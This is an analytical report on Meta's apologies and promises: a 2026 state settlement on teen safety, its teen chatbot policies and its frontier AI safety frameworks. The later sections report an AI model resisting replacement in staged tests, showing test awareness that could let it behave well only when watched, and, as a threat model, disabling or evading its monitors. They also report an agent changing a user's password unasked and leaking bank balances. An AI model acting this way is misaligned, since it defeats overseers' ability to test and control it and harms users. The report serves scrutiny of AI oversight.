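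Meta said it would invest in better detection of both under-13s and teenagers who give an adult birthday. It also wants laws that make app stores verify ages and pass the information on. Such laws could help, because a family would have to prove a child's age only once, but they would also shift much of the work to other companies. Meta can no longer drop a disappointing age check, as it did in 2025, because the accuracy targets are now part of a court judgment.

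### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The 2012 consent order let Facebook pick its own assessor, subject to the FTC's approval.

The auditor can question Meta's staff and examine its systems, raw data and internal documents. It can take concerns straight to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding".

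Access to raw data matters most here, because it should let the auditor find out how often the protections fail. Meta has also agreed to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences. Fairplay had asked for something close to this, but wanted the results published.

The public will probably not see the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, welcomed independent verification of Meta's statements but noted that the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential. The FTC's assessor worked under similar conditions, and the public learned little about the gaps it found. Parents will depend on the attorneys general to read the reports carefully and act on them for ten years, through elections and staff changes.

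### Meta's position and its critics

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It presents the settlement as a partnership with the attorneys general that sets "a new industry standard" and builds on Teen Accounts. That description is generous, given that Meta settled in the second week of a trial. It is partly accurate, though, because several terms extend or preserve protections that Meta had already introduced.

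Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he was done apologizing, and the settlement required Meta to pay and make reforms but not to admit fault. The reforms may help teenagers more than an apology would, because a court can enforce them.

Béjar, who had testified at the trial the week before, called the settlement "a significant milestone" but warned parents and officials not to take it as an "all clear". In his view it "addresses but does not solve" serious problems. Two other critics were more specific about what was missing:

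- King noted that the settlement leaves infinite scroll alone. This is the design that keeps loading posts so that a user never reaches the end.
- Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law, said it relies too heavily on parents and does too little about algorithms designed to keep children in the apps.

Jain is right that the strongest controls over the feed need a parent or teenager to act. Her criticism applies less to the daily limit and the night block, which start automatically. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at AEI, partly defends the negotiators in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). He observes that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one.

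Haley Hinkle of Fairplay said that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had admitted that the law can regulate the design of its platforms. I doubt Meta admitted that much, because a company can accept a rule to end a lawsuit and still argue elsewhere that no state may impose it. The New Mexico judge had just accepted part of that argument.

### Approval, and the cases still open

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, the day it was filed. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that she first pressed the lawyers on its details and raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep its legal advice secret. Some reporters wrote their stories before she signed, so those stories describe the approval as pending.

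Her approval turned the terms into a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. The California Attorney General's Office promised the changes "within months" in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), and the age checks are due within a year, so it is too early to say whether the reforms work. They do at least have a fixed term of ten years, whereas Zuckerberg seldom said how long the reforms he promised would last.

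The settlement ended the participating states' consumer-protection and children's-privacy claims, with an exception for certain other investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. Individuals and school districts can still sue. Meta had settled the first federal school-district case in May, along with Google, TikTok and Snap, and the next one, brought by a district in Tucson, Arizona, was due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought Meta might succeed in pushing its rivals toward strict age checks, but he did not think the settlement would "stop the bleeding" from all the other lawsuits.

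### A reported apology to India

Zuckerberg may have apologized again that month, to the Indian government. On 5 August a Meta delegation that included Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, met India's information technology minister in New Delhi. The government had summoned Meta's executives after Facebook briefly restricted a post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Meta had already apologized for the restriction and blamed its automated filters, but the ministry found that explanation inadequate.

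Afterward, government sources told reporters that Zuckerberg had "sent his apologies" for child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and "errors in operating the platform". The Indian news agencies PTI and IANS reported the claim in *Meta CEO apologises for child abuse, deepfake content; errors in operating platform* (2026) and *Mark Zuckerberg apologises to India over child abuse, deepfake content* (2026), respectively.

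The evidence for it is thin. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, quite possibly the same ones, and neither includes a statement from Zuckerberg or confirmation from Meta. The officials also had a reason to describe the meeting as a success. That day, a parliamentary committee had given Zuckerberg three days to make an "unqualified apology" over the Modi post, and officials were warning that Meta could lose its legal protection for what users post. The delegation may well have passed on some expression of regret, but its wording is unknown, and it would be a mistake to count it alongside Zuckerberg's public apologies.

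Meta promised the ministry that from 28 July, posts by Modi and other prominent accounts would get several extra levels of checks involving senior company officials. This should make Meta less likely to mistakenly remove a prime minister's post again, but it doesn't help ordinary users whose posts the same filters remove by mistake.

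## Promises about AI chatbots for teenagers

Teenagers can also talk to AI chatbots on Meta's apps. Most posts on Instagram come from other users, but Meta's own software writes a chatbot's replies, so Meta has much more control over them. Its promises about these chatbots are the closest test so far of whether its cycle of apology and reform extends to AI.

Meta offers two kinds of chatbot. Meta AI is a general assistant that answers questions and helps with tasks such as schoolwork. AI characters have personalities, and users message them one to one, much as they would a friend. Meta released companion chatbots of this kind in early 2024, and teenagers could reach them in the same apps they used to message their friends.

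### The rules Reuters found

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information and make racist comments.

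According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Global News, which carried the Reuters report, said Meta had confirmed that the document was authentic. Earlier that month, Meta had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. It said they were an error and inconsistent with its broader policies.

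The Wall Street Journal had already found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual roleplay with users of any age and that some of them posed as minors. ParentsTogether Action, a children's advocacy group, warned about the chatbots the same month, according to Common Dreams. Meta therefore had about four months to review its rules before Reuters asked about them.

In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, distinguishes between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it itself. Meta's defense in New Mexico, that "bad actors" are hard to find, doesn't apply to its chatbots, because Meta built them and wrote their rules.

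### What the staff had said

The New Mexico lawsuit revealed more about how the chatbots came about. The state obtained internal emails and messages from Meta and made some of them public on 26 January 2026, shortly before the trial. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, describes them:

- In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, who headed Meta's child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this.
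- In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", and that adults should not have romantic chats with underage characters.
- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and adults to be free to have racier conversations.
- In March two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.
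- Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He said even those documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed staff not to make explicit chatbots available to younger users or let adults create underage chatbots for romance.

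Stone was right about those two instructions, and Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The claim that he rejected parental controls comes from an employee repeating what other managers had said. But the instructions do not contradict the rest of the filing, because a ban on explicit conversations with younger teenagers would still have allowed romantic ones, which the 2025 rules permitted.

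The messages also make it harder to believe that the permission was simply a bad sentence someone missed in a 200-page document. Employees were discussing romantic chatbots for under-18s more than a year before Reuters saw the document.

The meeting about less restrictive rules took place 20 days after Zuckerberg apologized to the families at the Senate hearing. Meta had just given parents a veto over changes to a teenager's message settings. If the employee's account is right, Zuckerberg rejected a similar parental power over chatbots within about two months.

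### From new training to a suspension

Meta made its first promise about two weeks after the Reuters report. It announced interim changes to its chatbots' training that were meant to keep them from discussing inappropriate topics with teenagers, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*.

On 17 October Meta promised controls for parents. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote as the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work that parents would be able to do three things:

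1. Turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters.
2. Block particular characters.
3. See which topics the teenager had discussed with the characters or with Meta AI.

The changes would begin "early next year", first on Instagram and in four English-speaking countries. Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant or read full conversations. According to the court filing, staff had asked a year and a half earlier for parents to be able to turn off generative AI altogether, which was more than Meta was now promising.

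Mosseri and Wang also listed the protections already in place. Teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on topics such as education, sports and hobbies. The characters were not supposed to have unsuitable conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parents could limit total time on the app, including time with chatbots, to as little as 15 minutes a day. They wrote that Meta's "goal" was for its AI not to give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and up. Meta could hardly break a commitment worded this way, because even many bad replies would not prove that it had stopped pursuing the goal.

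Meta did not release the parental switch for AI characters. On 23 January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide "in the coming weeks", until it had built a new version. The suspension covered anyone who had given a teenage birthday and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's software flagged as a likely teenager. Both groups could still use Meta AI.

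Sophie Vogel, a Meta spokesperson, said the company did not want to build the controls twice, once for the old characters and again for the new ones (Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*). This is a sensible reason for not adding controls to the old characters, but it doesn't fully explain why Meta removed them when it could have left them running. Perhaps it did not want to keep offering them to teenagers without the controls it had promised. The New Mexico trial was also days away (Fortune, 2026), although nothing shows that it prompted the decision.

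Fortune wrote that Meta "quietly" disclosed the suspension in an update to its October post. Meta had announced the end of its age check for adult birthdays in much the same way in 2025. But this time the news was hard to miss because Meta also explained the decision to reporters.

Meta missed its deadline for the switch, but the suspension gave teenagers stronger protection. The switch would have helped only those whose parents supervised their accounts and chose to use it, while the suspension applied to every teenager Meta could identify. The previous September, Senator Edward Markey (2025) had asked Meta to keep minors away from all its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe. Meta suspended only the characters, and it never said that safety was the reason.

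### What parents can see now

Meta released the topic summaries in April 2026, for parents who supervise a teenager's account. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says the summaries started in five countries and would reach the rest within weeks. Parents see the topics the teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, even if it refused to answer. According to a Meta help page, they see at most ten topics at a time, and the teenager can see the same list.

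The summaries are very general. If one girl asks Meta AI how to train for a race and another asks how to hide from her parents that she is exercising to lose weight, both conversations could appear as "fitness" under "Health and Wellbeing". A good argument for this is that teenagers may stop asking for help if their parents can read every question. But a parent could learn from the summaries what to talk about and still not know that something is wrong.

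Alerts to parents should help with the most dangerous cases. In April Meta said it was developing a way to warn parents when a teenager tried to discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, and it announced the alerts on 16 July, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). Meta also set up a council of outside experts to advise on AI for teenagers.

All of this depends on supervision. Meta reported in April that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but did not say what share of American teenagers that was. If the share had doubled from 2% to 4%, for example, 96% would still be unsupervised.

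In October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose the stricter Limited Content setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Later that month it launched Waddle World, an AI app in which children raise a virtual pet (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*). The AI characters were apparently still unavailable to teenagers, and Meta had given no date for their return.

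### Whether the limits held

No outsider seems to have published a repeat of The Wall Street Journal's test since Meta changed the training, so it is unknown whether Meta AI now stays within its limits with teenagers. Béjar and the university researchers tested Instagram's safety tools in 2025, but they finished in July, before the Reuters report.

A tester can check the suspension fairly easily by opening a teenage account and looking for the AI characters. It is harder to tell how many teenagers still have access because they signed up with an adult's birth date.

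The limits on conversation are much harder to check because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it gave an unsuitable reply in one conversation out of 500, a tester who held 50 conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no unsuitable replies (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90), but a million conversations would produce about 2,000 of them.

### Investigations and the settlement

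Senator Josh Hawley, who in 2024 had asked Zuckerberg to apologize, opened an investigation soon after the Reuters report. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every version of its rules. Hawley wanted to know who had approved them, how long they had applied and whether Meta had misled the public about its safeguards. A group of 44 state attorneys general also wrote to Meta and other AI companies about the risks to children.

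The August 2026 settlement does not appear to cover chatbots specifically. Meta agreed to maintain its 13+ content standards and applies a similar standard to its AI, but it is unclear whether the court could enforce that promise for a chatbot's replies. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected the states to turn to chatbots next.

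The New Mexico order, which Meta plans to appeal, does cover chatbots, since it bars them from romantic or sexualized exchanges with users.

By November several states were investigating another Meta AI product, the Muse agent, over reports that it had shown users other people's bank balances (MadRobot, *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent*, 2026). That inquiry is about privacy, not teenagers.

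### How this compares with the earlier cases

As with Beacon and Cambridge Analytica, Meta acted on its chatbots under outside pressure. Journalists exposed the problem, and Meta changed its chatbot rules when they asked about them. But the evidence that employees foresaw the problem is stronger than it was for Beacon, because New Mexico obtained and published staff messages.

Meta announced new training two weeks after the Reuters report and about four months after The Wall Street Journal's test. Counted from the Reuters report, its response was slower than the three days it took over News Feed but faster than the 23 days it took to change Beacon's default.

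Zuckerberg does not appear to have apologized publicly for the chatbots. Meta called the rules an error, and its October post presented the new controls as help for busy parents, without mentioning the Reuters report. The rest of the cycle still followed, and the suspension protected more teenagers than many of the fixes that Meta had paired with an apology.

| Promise | Delivered? | Worked? | Lasted? | Could an outsider check? |
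|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chatbots off unsuitable topics with teenagers (August 2025) | Yes, by Meta's account | Unknown | Unknown | Whether the limits can fail, but not how often |
| Let parents turn off or block AI characters (October 2025) | Apparently not | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, once the controls exist |
| Show parents the topics of AI chats (October 2025) | Yes for Meta AI, from April 2026 | Partly, for supervised teenagers | Yes, and Meta extended it in October 2026 | Parents see the topics but can't compare them with the chats |
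| Suspend teenagers' access to AI characters (January 2026) | Apparently | Unknown for teenagers posing as adults | Apparently still in force in late 2026 | Yes, with a test account |
| Alert parents to talk of suicide or self-harm (spring 2026) | Announced in July 2026 | Unknown | Too early to say | Partly, with test accounts |

Meta could make its first promise easier to check by publishing its current chatbot rules. Without them, a tester who finds a disturbing reply can't tell whether the chatbot broke the rules or followed them. In 2025, it took a news agency with a copy of the rules to show that they allowed some of the worst replies.

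## Meta's pledges on advanced AI and what enforces them

Meta does publish rules for its most capable models. They cover far greater dangers than a bad chatbot reply, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer shut down. Meta has made five sets of pledges about such models since 2023. It could break the early ones without financial penalty, but state laws have begun to impose penalties.

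| Pledge | Deadline | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None for most of them | Anyone, but only from what Meta discloses | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published framework by February 2025 | Anyone can see whether it exists | Criticism |
| Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Before each release | Mostly Meta itself | Criticism, at the time |
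| Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Before each release, with a public report at about the same time | Meta, with some outside testers | A fine under California law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The auditors | None known, since the accord is voluntary |

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Meta and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, to report publicly what the models could and could not do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The other commitments covered sharing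 information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-generated images and sound, studying the risks to society, and using AI on problems such as disease.

The commitment to protect model weights meant less for Meta than for most of its rivals, because Meta often published its models' weights for anyone to download, after which there was no reason to protect them.

In May 2024 Meta signed the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company had to publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what level of risk it would not accept. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risks below its limits was not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company set those limits itself, so it could decide how strict its promise would be.

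Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Meta kept this promise on time by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

### How Meta's framework works

Meta (2025) set out a procedure that its later framework largely keeps:

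1. Meta names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical weapons to people with little skill.
2. It works out "threat scenarios", which are ways in which somebody could use a model to bring about such an outcome.
3. It tests how much the model would help with each scenario.
4. It rates the model's risk as moderate, high or critical.
5. It adds safeguards if necessary, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

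The framework covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria: it must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable in its effects. Most of the harms behind Zuckerberg's apologies would fail at least one. A chatbot that flirts with children or an assistant that leaks a bank balance falls outside the framework, and Meta handles such problems through other processes.

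### The two frameworks compared

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version in April 2026, after 14 months.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| "High" risk | The model gives significant help toward a threat scenario | Deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to one |
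| Response to "high" | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| "Critical" risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't prevent this in the planned deployment | The same, or developing the model further could itself substantially contribute to one |
| Response to "critical" | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
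| Who may use a high-risk model before release | A core research team | Meta will tighten access, but names no group |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Public record | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Changes to the framework | Meta "expects" to update it | Meta reviews it at least once a year and updates it "as appropriate" |

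The change from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026 is less of a retreat than it looks, because it altered the label more than the rule. Suppose testers find that a new model can help untrained people complete several laboratory steps at which they normally fail. Under either version, Meta would rate the model "high", hold it back, add safeguards and release it only once it judged the risk to be moderate. The 2026 label refers to the safeguards and release rather than the initial hold.

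The change at the critical level matters more. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would pause development while it investigated and would resume only once it had found adequate safeguards. The 2026 table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A later, stricter passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate before development continues, but Meta will decide which passage to follow if the two conflict.

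In other places the new version is stricter. The 2025 framework's main hacking scenario required a model to break into a corporate network with the best available defenses, without human help. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called that version's cyber thresholds "very high". The 2026 scenario requires only that a model substantially contribute to an attack on a network with typical defenses.

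Meta also closed a loophole involving competitors' models. Under the 2025 version, an outcome counted only if nobody could already achieve it with existing tools, which could have included other companies' AI models. Once a competitor had released an equally dangerous model, Meta could have argued that its own added nothing new. Under the 2026 version, Meta judges what its model adds compared with a world without general-purpose AI.

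Loss of control is the largest addition. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Instead of trying to list every disaster that could follow, Meta watches two things that people need to stay in control:

- **Testing before release.** This could fail if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if a model behaves well in tests and differently afterward.
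- **Monitoring in use.** This could fail if a model disables the software that watches it or learns to hide its behavior from that software.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Naming the officials who approve a release makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, is also one of the two executives running Meta's effort to catch up with its rivals, so he has a strong reason to approve. Meta's board has general oversight, and the framework gives no outsider a veto. Outside experts take part "where appropriate", and Meta decides when that is.

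Meta can also rewrite either version on its own. The 2025 framework made rewriting part of the response to a critical rating. If a model appeared able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta would look for remaining obstacles to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. This could be good science, because a model that completes one step of an attack may still fail at the next. It also means Meta could respond to finding a dangerous model with a new test instead of a halt.

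The new version adds several promises that outsiders can check more easily. Meta will publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down, and will report how well the models follow it. Meta set no date for the spec. It will also give the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. Employees will be able to report breaches anonymously, but their reports will go to the two officials who approve releases as well as to Meta's internal governance staff.

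### The first reports on Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, was the first test of the new framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework on 8 April, together with the main results of Muse Spark's safety tests. The full report, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, so Meta either published it almost three weeks after the announcement or published it earlier and then revised it. The framework calls only for publication "in a timely manner".

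Meta found that without safeguards the model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect people who kept trying. It then rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower and released the model. In one test, the deployed system refused 98% of biological requests, compared with 59% to 95% for three rival models.

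The April announcement described "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", but the full report includes less favorable results. Attackers who adapted their questions over several turns got Muse Spark to break its content rules 44.6% of the time, a higher rate than for two of its three rivals. In staged tests of misaligned behavior as an agent, such as resisting replacement, it scored 47.7%, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero.

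Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, reported that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that the model often stated in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. A model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them, which is one of the routes to loss of control listed in the framework. Meta later found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. It also conceded that behavioral tests alone can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

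Publishing a finding like this is good evidence of follow-through. Meta could have left it out, and few outsiders would have known.

### "High risk" before safeguards

On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which other companies could build into their own software. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that, without safeguards, the model reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons and that Meta could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk in both areas as moderate or lower.

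The cyber rating came from a deliberately sensitive procedure. Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests show otherwise. A model with a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt would reach that level (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

Muse Spark 1.1 was much weaker than its rivals on the harder tests. It scored 0.5% on one set of realistic attacks, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's rating was therefore cautious, which counts in the company's favor.

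Meta also reported large improvements on the weaknesses it had disclosed in April. Lower scores are safer in the first three rows of the table, while a higher score in the last row means the model is better at hacking.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks content rules under attack | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Follows hostile instructions hidden in text it reads | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
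| Misaligned behavior as an agent | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Solves hacking puzzles on one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |

The first row gives Muse Spark 1.0 a much better score than the 44.6% in the April report, so Meta probably changed the test, and the two reports aren't directly comparable on this point. A company can also raise its score by training for the kind of situation a test uses. Even so, all three safety results in the table improved sharply within about three months.

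Meta did not break its promise by releasing a "high risk" model, because both frameworks permit release once safeguards are in place. Outsiders can only partly test whether those safeguards work as well as Meta believes. They can send the model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses, but they can't test the systems that monitor for persistent misuse. Meta describes those systems only in outline because a full description would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on Meta's judgment that the safeguards were good enough for release.

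### The delay and launch of the Muse agent

The Muse agent is a separate product that runs on Meta's models. It carries out tasks for its users and can connect to their email, calendars and other services. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed the agent for months for safety reasons.

The New York Times independently reported the delay and how it ended. 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes an August meeting at which Zuckerberg discussed a new threat from Instinct with Wang and Nat Friedman, who runs Meta's AI products. Instinct, a company with 14 employees, had built a similar agent that was spreading fast. According to three people who knew about the meeting, Zuckerberg feared losing ground and said Muse could launch despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of recent safety problems, including a test in which Muse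 changed a user's password without permission. Loupia (2026), in *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?*, gives the same account in French. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

Holding back a product for months is expensive, so it is better evidence that Meta takes safety seriously than any sentence in a framework. But if the report is right, Meta ended the delay because a competitor appeared, not because it had solved the problems. In that case, the Chief AI Officer's formal power to withhold approval may have little effect when the chief executive wants to launch.

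Meta did substantial safety work in the meantime. Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that engineers designed the system assuming attackers would sometimes fool the agent. Each user's agent runs in an isolated part of its own virtual computer and never sees the user's real passwords. Everything the agent sends outside must pass through a separate program that it can't override. Meta also offered up to $300,000 to anyone who reported a serious flaw. Sheasha warned that the agent "can and will still make mistakes".

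Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) is based on internal posts in which Meta employees described their experiences with the agent. It sent one employee two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. It reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not knowingly given it access to. A colleague found that the agent had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default.

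The notification access was opt-out, as Beacon was in 2007. The bank balances may have belonged to another user, which would be a serious leak, or the agent may have made them up, as it did with details of some purchases.

None of this appears to violate the framework, but it is relevant to how Meta decides when a product is safe enough, because the same executives also judge the catastrophic risks.

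### How outsiders have scored Meta

Three studies from 2025 offer some outside evidence. All of them predate the current framework, and they measure different things.

METR checked the written frameworks of 12 companies for nine elements, such as risk thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Only Meta's 2025 framework and those of five other companies had all nine. This shows that Meta's framework was fairly complete, but it doesn't show whether Meta followed it.

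A study from August 2025 came closer to measuring follow-through. It scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, based on their public disclosures. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored 83%, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki on AI risk. Scores varied too widely to estimate Meta's conduct from the average. The method also can't distinguish a company that neglects security from one that handles it well but doesn't disclose what it does.

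The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Meta received a D in the Winter 2025 index. EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Practices* reports that no company did better than a C+, and that all of them got a D or worse for their plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Such grades depend on what the panel considers adequate, and this panel set a high standard, but Meta still scored well below the leaders.

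Meta's 2026 reports would probably improve its marks for disclosure. A new study using the same method as the August 2025 one could show by how much.

### A new accord, and a call Meta did not sign

On 29 September 2026, Meta joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

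These dates make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By New Year's Day it should be clear whether Meta has an auditor. It will take longer to learn what the auditor may examine, whether anyone will publish the results and what happens if those results are bad. The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the standards, so they may have to start work without knowing what counts as a pass. Facebook's first privacy assessor, under the FTC's 2012 order, had a similar problem because the order set only a loose standard.

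Meta has been more reluctant to make commitments outside the United States. In July 2025 it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but Meta and Google did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but The Next Web noted that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Meta's absence suggests some reluctance to make joint promises, though signing would have added little to its obligations.

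Zuckerberg has also rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic have called for. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that he repeated this position in October, the week Meta released its more powerful Muse Wonder models. One objection to a slowdown is that a single company can defeat it by refusing to join, because the others will not want to fall behind. Meta would face the same pressure if it ever had to keep its promise to stop developing a dangerous model, because it would be stopping alone, in a year when it planned to spend $145 billion on computing and other capital projects.

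### The AI pledges under the four tests

| Promise | Delivered? | Worked? | Lasted? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes, on time | It gave Meta a procedure to follow | Meta replaced it after 14 months | Yes |
| Publish a report on each frontier model (April 2026) | Yes for Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 | Yes, the reports disclose real weaknesses | Too early to say | Yes |
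| Add safeguards to "high risk" models before release | Yes, by Meta's account | Unknown outside Meta's tests | Too early to say | Refusals, but not the monitoring |
| Stop or restrict a "critical" model | No model has received this rating in Meta's reports | Not applicable | Meta softened the wording in 2026 | Only if Meta discloses the rating |
| Hire an outside auditor (September 2026) | Due by 31 December 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

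### What state law adds

California was the first state to turn such pledges into legal duties. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, as quoted by METR. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Meta published its current framework three months after the law took effect, so the company apparently has a legal duty to follow the framework.

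The law slightly limits Meta's freedom to amend the framework. A developer can make a material change without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and explain its reasons within 30 days. It also violates the law if it misleads the public about its compliance.

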